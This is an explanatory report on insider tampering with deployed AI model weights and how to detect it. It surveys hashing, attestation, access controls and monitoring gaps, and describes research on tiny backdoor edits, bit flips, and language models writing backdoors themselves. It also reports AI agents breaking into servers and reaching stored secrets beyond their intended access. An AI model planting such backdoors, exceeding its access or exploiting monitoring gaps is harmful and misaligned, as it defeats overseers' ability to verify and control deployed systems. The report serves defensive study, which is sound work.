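# Detecting small unauthorized changes to deployed AI model weights by insiders

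## What does it mean to check that a served model is the audited one?

A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Before an AI company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside testers audit it for dangerous abilities and hidden behavior. Their findings apply to the exact weights they tested. The company then copies those weights, converts them and loads them onto the machines that answer users. An insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the company's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive, could alter the weights at several points in this process. The audit would then describe a different model from the one people are using.

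Checking for such a change means comparing the reference weights with those of the served model. The reference weights are the exact copy that the auditors examined and the company approved. The served model is the one that answers users, with its weights as loaded on the serving machines. A weight edit, which directly changes some of the weights and possibly very few, is harder to notice than replacing the whole model. Comparing two files is a solved problem, but the served model is not a file, and ordinary engineering has rearranged its bytes several times by the time it answers a question.

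### From the checkpoint to the answer

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and some of its operators publish how they run it. It has 2.8 trillion weights. In a July 2026 deployment report on Moonshot AI's page for the model, a user says the checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights, takes up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files. Anyone who can write to the storage holding these files can change the weights in them. Checking the weights is also simplest in storage, using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, so a company that kept the hashes of the audited files can hash the stored files and compare.

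Operators often convert a checkpoint to lower precision before serving it, storing each number in fewer bits to save memory and time. For its release of Kimi K3, NVIDIA (2026) converted the weights of the model's experts (896 specialist subnetworks, 16 of which process each token) from one 4-bit format to another, and cut some of the attention weights from 16 bits to 8. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* is a separate conversion of the same checkpoint, made with AMD's own tool. A checkpoint can therefore have several legitimate versions whose hashes differ from the original's. Anyone who runs the conversion or can write to its output can also tamper with the weights, and the hash mismatch won't raise suspicion because honest conversions produce one too. The company needs a new hash for the converted file and a reason to believe that the conversion did only what it should.

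Steady benchmark scores are poor evidence that nobody has touched the weights, because scores can stay nearly the same even after most of a model's weights are re-encoded. NVIDIA ran six benchmarks on a 2.8-trillion-weight model and on a converted version with most of its weights re-encoded. The largest gap was on a test of telecom customer service, where the score fell from 0.8063 to 0.7983. On two of the other five benchmarks, the converted model scored less than half a percentage point lower, and on three it scored slightly higher.

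No single chip holds a model of this size. NVIDIA tested its version on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with a startup of about 18 minutes. The user on Moonshot's page spread the original over sixteen older GPUs in two machines, about 103 gigabytes on each GPU, and waited 11 minutes for the weights to load. According to LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from the group behind the serving software SGLang, the software reads the weights from disk during this time, cuts them into one shard per GPU, lowers their precision if the operator has asked for that, and repacks them. The weights in memory therefore may not match any file on disk byte for byte. Anyone who can modify the loading code could also change the weights it writes into memory. Modified serving code is routine. For example, NVIDIA's version of Kimi K3 shipped with a patch to the serving software that it needed to run in the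 tested setup.

Once loaded, the weights stay in GPU memory, sometimes even after the program using them stops. LMSYS describes a background process that holds them there while the serving program restarts, so that the new program can use them without rereading them from disk. The process records a fingerprint of its configuration, which covers the model's path, how the model is split, the quantization settings and the number format. Two sets of weights with different values could share all of these settings and so have the same fingerprint.

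Serving software can also overwrite weights while a server is running. vLLM (2026), another widely used serving program, documents how to update all or some of a running model's weights. SGLang's *Native APIs* describes loading new weights from disk without a restart if the architecture and size stay the same, and LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) covers the same kind of update for a model with a trillion weights. Engineers built these features for training, where one copy of a model generates answers while another learns from them, and the two must stay in sync. A check made only at startup therefore gives little assurance about which weights the server uses later.

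The last stages are computation and sampling. The machines use the weights and the user's text to compute a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and then draw one at random. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this process for the company's model, Claude, which runs on three makes of chip and is spread over tens of chips or more at a time. Claude's sampler draws only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Because the draw is random, two people who send the same question to the same unmodified weights can get different answers. A check that uses only the answers therefore has to compare distributions, which takes many samples.

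### When behavior changes and the weights do not

Anthropic wrote that postmortem because infrastructure bugs alone had made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different context length, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another surfaced when engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix an older bug. The rewrite removed a workaround that had been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, and in some configurations that method then returned entirely wrong ones. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting.

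The causes of a second episode, in spring 2026, were even further removed from the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line limiting the length of replies that was added to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's words. The line passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations showed that it lowered the score on one of them by 3%.

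These were accidents, but the same routes are open to someone acting on purpose. An insider could alter the system prompt, the serving code or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software applies on top of the main ones, and every hash of the main weights would still match. *Served model* therefore needs a fuller definition than a list of numbers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for testing models that vendors host, writes the vendor's claim as

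C = (m, ν, q, φ, E)

where m is the model family, ν the version, q the numerical precision, φ the settings for decoding and serving, and E the behavior of the interface, such as the format for calling outside tools. A check on the weights speaks to the first three terms at most. A check on answers responds to nearly everything at once, which makes it broad and also hard to interpret: *Ventor-QTest* treats a deviation as a difference from the reference and leaves open whether the served model is worse, since some deviations do no harm and a few help.

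Innocent deviations are also common. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a third of the audited services offering Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, deviated from the reference weights. A check that flagged every deviation would raise alarms so often that an insider's edit would not stand out.

### Integrity, and why theft got the attention

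Information security has three aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping things unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behavior. They argue that integrity has received the least attention of the three. Companies already work on availability because outages cost them revenue. Confidentiality has a standard reference in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND on protecting model weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

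RAND's later guidance, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, also focuses more on theft than on tampering. It warns that weights may be "stolen or altered", but it matches all six of its controls for the weights of deployed models, including encryption, restricted access and secure servers, to threats of model theft or extraction. The only other threat it lists is a flaw in how interfaces authorize their users. The explanations occasionally mention tampering, and some of the controls would help prevent it by keeping people from reaching the weights. Encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen file, but it helps much less against tampering, because the serving machines must decrypt the weights to use them and an insider may be one of the people who run those machines.

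How visible a change is also depends on what the attacker wants. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model, from subversion, which makes the model serve someone else's interests. Performance monitoring tends to reveal sabotage. Some forms of subversion are harder to detect than others. A consistent political slant is fairly easy to find by asking many political questions. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger, so it can stay dormant through a whole audit. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a more advanced form, sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model secretly schemes for someone across all sorts of situations without a trigger. They judged the models of the time incapable of this but expected that to change soon.

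In separate work, Banerjee points out that a backdoor trigger that appears in a great many inputs will probably be found in testing, while an obscure one is easier to hide but reaches fewer targets. This tradeoff somewhat protects the general public, but it does very little for a chosen victim if the attacker can also place the trigger where that victim's model will read it.

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights as a lower priority than poisoned training data because they consider direct changes easy to detect. They give two examples: setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise to weights sharply raises the model's prediction error, which developers record at every saved checkpoint. Their argument depends on the edit damaging the model in general, as in these two examples of sabotage, but an edit made for subversion aims to leave general performance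 alone. It also depends on developers running these checks, and Banerjee "wouldn't be surprised" if developers in a hurry skip them.

### Four kinds of tampering

Three tools besides the plain hash matter for telling the kinds of tampering apart. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved a particular hash, so an insider who alters a file and recomputes its hash still lacks a valid signature. Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, of what software or data that hardware has loaded. A behavioral canary is a test prompt with a known expected response, sent to the served model again and again to reveal a change. (Engineers also use "canary" for the small group that receives new software first, and Anthropic's postmortem uses it in that sense.)

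| What the insider did | Does the approved file still match its hash? | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in another model | Yes, if the approved file stays in place | Hashing the files that the servers really load; comparing answers with those of the reference weights |
| Edited the file on disk | No | Checking hash and signature before every load |
| Edited the weights in memory | Yes | Attestation that extends to the running weights; repeated comparison of answers; canaries, if the edit affects them |
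| Edited the weights before the company recorded the reference | Yes | Examining the weights themselves; records of training |

An attacker who swaps the whole model does not need to be subtle. Banerjee notes that a swap bypasses every defense built around training data, since the attacker can train the poisoned model elsewhere and bring it in at the end. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, describes a company that audits its models but does not reliably prevent anyone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. The author suspects that frontier companies are in that position now, though the note offers no survey of company practice, and calls the gap purely an information security problem that machine-learning research cannot solve.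 Banerjee and Aarne recommend verifying at intervals that served models match reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

The same remedy works well for an edit on disk, as long as the company keeps a signed hash for every converted version and not only for the original. An edit in memory is harder to detect because the files on disk still match their hashes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes between checking that stored data matches an earlier record, which hashes can do, and checking that a computation was run correctly. The system it presents, for auditing outsourced training and inference, reruns parts of the computation inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter, and compares the results. Checking that given outputs came from a given set of weights is called inference verification.

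None of these checks can detect an edit made before the company records its reference hash. The hash will match, the signature will be valid, and the hardware will correctly attest to the weights, because they had already been altered when the company approved them. Banerjee and Aarne observe that there is no stable reference from earlier in training either, because training changes the weights at every step. They suggest recording each step, including the weights before and after it, the data used and the random seeds, but concede that storing so much would probably be a major bottleneck. Another approach would be to make training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, which they list as a subject for research.

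## Who inside a company could change the weights, and has it happened?

To change a model's weights, an insider needs write access, which is permission to modify stored files or running servers rather than only read them. An engineer who converts checkpoints or maintains the serving software may have this access as part of the job. A chief executive may not have it, but can tell someone to grant it.

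### Access and motive

Banerjee and Aarne consider four groups that might attack the integrity of an AI system: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations. They think nation-states are the most likely to try, because they have money, skill, strategic reasons and a record of sabotaging industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely. The threat of prosecution deters employees, but an employee who decides to act already has access and knows where monitoring is weak. The legal threat is also uncertain because, as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether US computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

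These ratings are rough judgments without numbers, and they cover every kind of attack on a model's integrity. An outsider can poison public training data without inside access, but would have to break in or recruit an insider to edit a deployed model's weights. Insiders should therefore probably rank higher for weight edits than they do overall.

Junior researchers and engineers have the most direct route to changing the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that these employees work hands-on with training pipelines and weights, and that their actions are less visible within the organization than an executive's. Their motive might be ideology or a grievance, even one as ordinary as a dispute over computing resources.

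A foreign intelligence service could also recruit or coerce an employee. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, includes coercion of staff among the attacks the company considered. Hiring checks do little against coercion, because the employee may have had no bad intentions when hired.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, executives can also often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that ought to catch them. A more powerful model would be more tempting, since a chief executive who secretly controlled it could use it to shape policy and public opinion. Banerjee and Aarne cite the corporate frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. None involved AI, but in each case concentrated power went unchecked for years.

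AI agents are insiders too once a company gives them accounts, code and tools. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies lessons from vetting human staff, describes the danger as a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals. Banerjee and Aarne give no likelihood for this group. They thought models at the time probably could not tamper with a successor's training, but might soon be able to.

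Events in 2026 make that judgment look dated. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on 41 of its servers. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords and access keys. This falls well short of editing weights, but it shows that agents can obtain access nobody meant to give them. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

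### What insiders have done so far

No publicly known case involves a covert edit to the weights of a deployed model. In the closest known cases, insiders changed a deployed model's instructions or interfered with models still in training.

Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged two unapproved changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, X users discovered that the prompt was keeping Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and reversed the change. On May 14, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, and for several hours the account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement quoted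 by IT-Online, xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts.

Neither change touched Grok's weights. Users noticed the changes from outside, and the public account of who made them comes from xAI. The company responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising that employees could no longer change them without review. It also announced a round-the-clock monitoring team, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Outsiders can spot a changed instruction in the published prompts, but an edit to the weights would not appear there.

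The ByteDance case may have involved weights, though not those of a deployed model. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern in August 2024 and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). A company memo alleged that the intern sabotaged a team's training runs by manipulating code and making unauthorized modifications (Mo and Goh, 2024). ByteDance had earlier called rumors of losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) dates the tampering to June and July 2024 and reports ByteDance's explanation that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business.

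People Matters lists more specific allegations, including that the intern altered colleagues' model weights and then attended the meetings where they tried to find the cause. These are a plaintiff's claims, the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing, and the detail about weights comes from a secondary source. Even if that detail is accurate, the weights belonged to models still in training, and ByteDance discovered the problem by investigating disruptions to that training.

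The insider cases of 2026 concern company secrets and employee access. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer who had taken hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In October US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) argued that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach.

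Contractors have also gone beyond the access their work required. A few people at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

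The lack of a known weight edit is weak evidence that none has happened. The Grok and ByteDance cases involved visible misbehavior, but a careful weight edit might not cause any. A company that never compared its served weights with a reference would be unlikely to find such an edit.

A more reassuring explanation comes from Banerjee, who argues in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable by planting a secret loyalty in Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, because it was not capable enough to do much for anyone. A sensible attacker would have waited for a better model. If that is right, the clean record so far is weak evidence about the next few years, since models are now much stronger.

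### Limiting who can write

The basic control is least privilege, which means each person gets only the permissions their job needs. Under plans Anthropic published in October 2024, researchers would work with models through tools, without touching the weights directly. Nobody would have permanent high-level access, and employees who needed it would get it temporarily.

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated this process. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An outsider who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights, and an insider has to explain the request to a colleague. But the colleague doesn't approve each thing the employee then does with the access.

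Reviewing the change itself matters more against tampering. Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and it assigns critical parts of those repositories to particular teams. Each commit (a recorded change) must carry a cryptographic signature that ties it to whoever made it.

Anthropic designed these measures mainly to prevent theft, and some of them don't protect against edits. For example, it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This would make copying out such a large file slow, but it wouldn't hinder someone who edits the weights in place.

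Another control is to separate the people who train models from the people who deploy them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize each deployment and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. They also recommend logging who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. A third person or group should hold the reference hashes and signing keys, or one person could change both a model and the record of it. The same rules have to cover updates to running servers.

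Monitoring is meant to catch what the other controls miss. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described how it monitors its staff and agents. Security software tracks actions on its servers and employees' devices, mainly to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders. People review code before it enters the shared codebases, and a Claude model checks whether each proposed change matches its description. Research code goes through this process less consistently.

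A separate AI supervisor monitors Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic's staff use most. For more than 90% of employees, it checks at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, along with the earlier steps of the task. It raises roughly 10,000 flags a week, which other models filter and summarize. Sampling like this is better at detecting a pattern of bad behavior than a single act, such as a one-time edit to the weights.

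Anthropic wrote that employees approve the agent's commands with little caution, probably because almost none of the commands they review are malicious. Two-person approval could weaken in the same way if requests are frequent and rarely refused.

Anthropic wants to replace this partial coverage with what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development activities. AI would analyze the records for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic says this is partly to ensure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated training. In August 2026, after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

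The goal refers to development, so it may not cover an edit made to a served model in a production server's memory. Using AI to read the records also creates a new target. If the model reading them shares its weights with the model an insider wants to alter, one edit could compromise both.

### The insider who can authorize the exception

Controls like these need exceptions so that someone can fix systems that break at night. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do in 2025. The controls place the fewest restrictions on the people who grant exceptions. A senior leader might also choose the second approver, set that person's pay and run the department that reads the logs. Two-person approval only works if the second person feels free to refuse, which is hardest when the request comes from a senior leader.

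The controls still make an unauthorized edit harder for an executive. Most executives don't handle weights themselves, so they would need an engineer to make the edit and another employee to approve it, and either could report them. In 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of its safety policy, under a document that also covers retaliation. AI agents could weaken this protection, because the executive would need one fewer human accomplice if an agent had an engineer's permissions and followed the order.

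Banerjee thinks the easiest path for a malicious insider is to persuade the company to deploy the compromised model willingly. Access controls don't help in that case because nobody breaks them. Banerjee proposes having independent teams sign off on each new model, keeping a record of the decision that nobody can alter, and bringing in outside auditors to review past deployments. Banerjee also expects changing a company's main model to take too much coordination for one team to push its own candidate through. That is a fair point about new models, but a small edit to a model already in service doesn't need that coordination.

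The best check on a dishonest executive is someone the executive cannot overrule. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and has had a say in choosing the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access than outside testers usually have. These arrangements make it more likely that someone would eventually discover an executive's edit, but as Anthropic describes them, none requires an outsider to sign off on a change to the weights before it takes effect.

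All full-time employees can also read the unredacted roadmap, which helps them notice when leaders fall short of it. Anthropic made the redactions partly to avoid informing attackers, but an attacker who works there full-time can read the redacted parts.

### What the controls cost

The common objection to these measures is that they slow research, because people who have to wait for approval run fewer experiments. Safety researchers may suffer most, since much of their work needs close access to the newest models. Banerjee and Aarne agree that many of the measures significantly reduce productivity, and they say this keeps companies from adopting them. They also note that dividing knowledge among the teams that filter training data gives more power to the few people who understand the whole process. Compartmentalizing work to limit what insiders can do may therefore make a few of them especially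 dangerous.

Anthropic's experience is partial evidence against the objection. The company said in 2025 that its added code reviews and signatures had not significantly slowed engineering, in part because Claude helps review routine changes. It gave no figures, and these are among the lighter controls. Isolating whole systems from outside networks is far more disruptive. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to move some of the systems that serve its models into isolated environments soon.

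Protecting served weights from edits is a sensible place to start because it need not restrict research much. The company mainly has to limit who can write to production, whereas preventing theft requires limiting who can read the weights, which gets in researchers' way. Researchers can still retrain, edit and break as many copies as they like, provided none reaches users without approval.

The delay then mostly affects engineers who repair live systems, and it could hurt users when a bug is making answers worse. A company could let one engineer act immediately in an emergency and require a second to review the change within hours. An insider could misuse that rule too, but the edit would stay live only until the review if the reviewer checked the weights and not just the engineer's account of the repair.

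## How small can a harmful edit be?

Changing one weight among billions can wreck a language model. Changing about one weight in 100,000 can give a model a hidden response to a chosen phrase while barely affecting its ordinary test scores. The single-weight edit is smaller but does more obvious damage, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how hard it is to notice.

### One weight or one bit

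Most individual weights matter very little. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a few exceptions, which they called super weights. Setting one of these to zero in Llama-7B, an early Meta model with about 7 billion weights, cut its average accuracy on seven tests of language and common sense from 70.1% to 35.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on a sample of Wikipedia. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, average accuracy fell by less than a point.

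In one example of the collapse, the prompt was "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without its super weight, the model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at the published positions in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In five other models, they chose which weights to zero by size alone and saw no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that some models have no super weights, but choosing by size may have missed them.

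Their results also show how a test can understate the damage. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its score on a set of school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The questions were multiple choice, and a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank four fixed answers sensibly.

Computers store each weight as a string of bits, usually 16 or fewer, so the smallest possible change to a model is one flipped bit. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched for the single bits that would do the most harm. Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion weights, or about 237 billion bits at 16 bits each. Flipping one bit cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 77% to zero. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68% to zero and Gemma 3 12B from 72% to zero. Guessing would have scored 25%, so these models had presumably stopped giving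 usable answers. The scores come from 100 questions and the most damaging of three runs, so they show the harm a careful search can find rather than the effect of a typical flip.

Models vary a lot in how fragile they are. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, ran 320 single-bit tests on each of three older models, using five methods to choose the bits. Accuracy fell by at least half in 120 of the tests on Mistral-7B, but in only three on Gemma-2-2B and two on Llama-2-7B. At least 14 other flips made Llama-2-7B give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the exam questions, although its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

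Random errors are far less dangerous than chosen ones. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each randomly flipped about 0.03% of the eligible bits in OPT-125M, a small model. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but the model collapsed in 26, and in some of those, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

Bits can also flip without anyone writing to the weights through software. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated a hardware attack that flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU and cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. An insider who can already write to the serving machines doesn't need this attack, but it means that weights in memory can change after the files have passed every check.

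### Edits that change only chosen answers

Sabotage this crude would not last long in a public service, because users would complain within minutes. An insider who wanted the model to keep running would need an edit that changes some answers and leaves the rest alone.

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, an early demonstration of a harmful edit. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to state one chosen falsehood. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The editing technique alters a whole block of weights in a simple pattern, so it changes millions of them, which is a large edit by later standards.

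Later work needed much smaller edits. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, changed a model's answers to selected questions by flipping fewer than 50 bits. In their example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers other questions correctly. They report little or no degradation on unrelated questions in models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. They also cite earlier research in which flipping fewer than 25 bits made models write harmful content they would otherwise refuse to produce.

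These edits have no trigger, so anyone who asks the altered question gets the false answer, and anyone who makes a harmful request can discover that the model no longer refuses. A backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears is a harder problem for a company, but in the published experiments it requires changing more weights.

### Seven neurons out of 12,000

Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, studied backdoors in agents, which are models that run commands on a computer for their users. They asked how few weights an attacker would have to change to control an agent. The threats they name include tampered downloads and an insider with write access before deployment.

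Zeng and colleagues ran their main test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with about 8 billion weights that works in a command terminal. They edited seven of the more than 12,000 small units, called neurons, in one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. The edit was meant to make the model issue a short fixed command when the trigger appeared. In the experiments, the command was harmless and only printed a message.

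A neuron of this type has three lists of weights. Two of them determine how strongly it responds to what the model has read, and the third determines what it contributes to the prediction of the next token. Each list is as long as the model's hidden dimension, the number of values with which the model represents each token internally. Nemotron-Terminal-8B derives from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096. The size of the edit is therefore

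7 neurons × 3 lists × 4,096 weights = 86,016 weights

86,016 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.001% of the model

At 16 bits per weight, that is about 172 kilobytes in a file of roughly 16 gigabytes.

On recorded agent sessions containing the trigger, the edited model predicted the full command 99.7% of the time. Fitting the edit to 23 example sessions instead of 2,405 lowered the rate only to 98.8%. The command appeared in none of the 2,169 sessions without the trigger, which is statistically compatible with a true leakage rate of up to about 1 in 700.

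Zeng and colleagues also measured how far the edit shifted the model's ordinary predictions, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Averaged over text without the trigger, it was 0.0022 for the edit fitted on the larger set and 0.0180 for the one fitted on 23 sessions. A standard inequality gives these numbers some meaning:

total probability moved ≤ √(KL ÷ 2)

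On average, the edit fitted on 2,405 sessions shifted at most about 3% of the probability between possible next tokens, and the edit fitted on 23 sessions shifted at most about 9%. Fitting on more examples mainly reduced the edit's effect when the trigger was absent and hardly changed how well the trigger worked.

The backdoor was less reliable in a larger model. Editing six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, made it produce the command in 83.7% of triggered sessions, or 51.0% with only 23 examples. Leakage was again zero, and the KL divergence was about as low, at 0.0024 and 0.0026. Zeng and colleagues ran ordinary benchmarks on this model without the trigger in the questions, including AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and Terminal-Bench, which sets practical tasks in a command terminal.

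| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger in text that comes up during the task | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor invisible to benchmarks, which slightly overstates what the scores show. The largest gap on AIME was 10 answers out of 240. On Terminal-Bench, with one attempt per task, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. Differences this small could easily be chance, but both edited versions dropped by the same amount, and more attempts might have shown a real loss. A company that saw such a drop after a routine update would probably not suspect tampering.

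A short command can do serious harm because it can fetch and run a longer program. Zeng and colleagues point out that the damage then depends on the agent's permissions, not on how many neurons were edited. An agent that holds passwords and has internet access could give the attacker both.

The command also has to match the format the agent's software requires, which varies between programs. Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B to work across several agent programs. The edited model predicted the exact action in 75% of triggered sessions with one program, 26% with another, and 40% with a third, whose format was not part of the training. An insider would usually know which software the company's agents run on, so this obstacle matters more to outsiders.

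### When a language model writes the edit

Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, autonomously discovered the idea behind these edits in February 2026. In two other studies from November 2026, researchers described a backdoor in plain English and asked language models to design and write the whole edit, without giving them a formula.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a cheap DeepSeek model to edit three small models, with between 0.8 and 3 billion weights, that classified film and business reviews as positive or negative. The editor had to insert a backdoor that would change a positive classification to negative whenever a specific symbol followed the review. It had a small set of labeled reviews and could test its edits as it worked, but it had no training tools or hints about where to edit.

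All 18 sessions produced a working backdoor. The symbol flipped 99.2% of positive reviews on average, and 97.6% of those of a kind the editor had not worked with. Scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. An average session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. In one session, the editor changed a single neuron of Llama-3.2-1B, whose three lists of 2,048 weights total 6,144, or 0.0005% of the model.

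The backdoors sometimes fired on text that only resembled the trigger. Liu and colleagues tried variants such as the symbol doubled or followed by a full stop, and in the worst case these raised the error rate on one class of reviews by 17 points. Users might eventually stumble on a backdoor that misfires that often.

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested five language models as editors on three target models. They made the task harder by letting the editors inspect the target's weights but not run it or see any examples of its task. All five backdoored a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did it by changing six of about 235,000 weights, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Four succeeded on an image classifier.

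Only GPT-6 Astra planted a working trigger in the language model, a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that sorts news articles by subject. It changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. The edited model then filed every triggered article under sports, and its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. The trigger worked at most 3.5% of the time in the other four editors' versions. Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights, almost a hundred times as many as Astra, but its trigger had no effect.

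Larger edits were thus no more effective, and smaller ones sometimes did more collateral damage. Of the successful edits to the image classifier, the one that changed the fewest weights reduced ordinary accuracy the most, from 92% to 69%. Wang, Lu and Li lack complete records of how many attempts each editor needed, so their results show that GPT-6 Astra can make successful edits, but not how often it would.

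The main consequence for insider risk is that tampering now takes less skill. An engineer with write access can now plant a simple backdoor in a small model without understanding how the model represents language. An AI agent with the same access might be able to do this without an engineer's help.

### A repair that carries something extra

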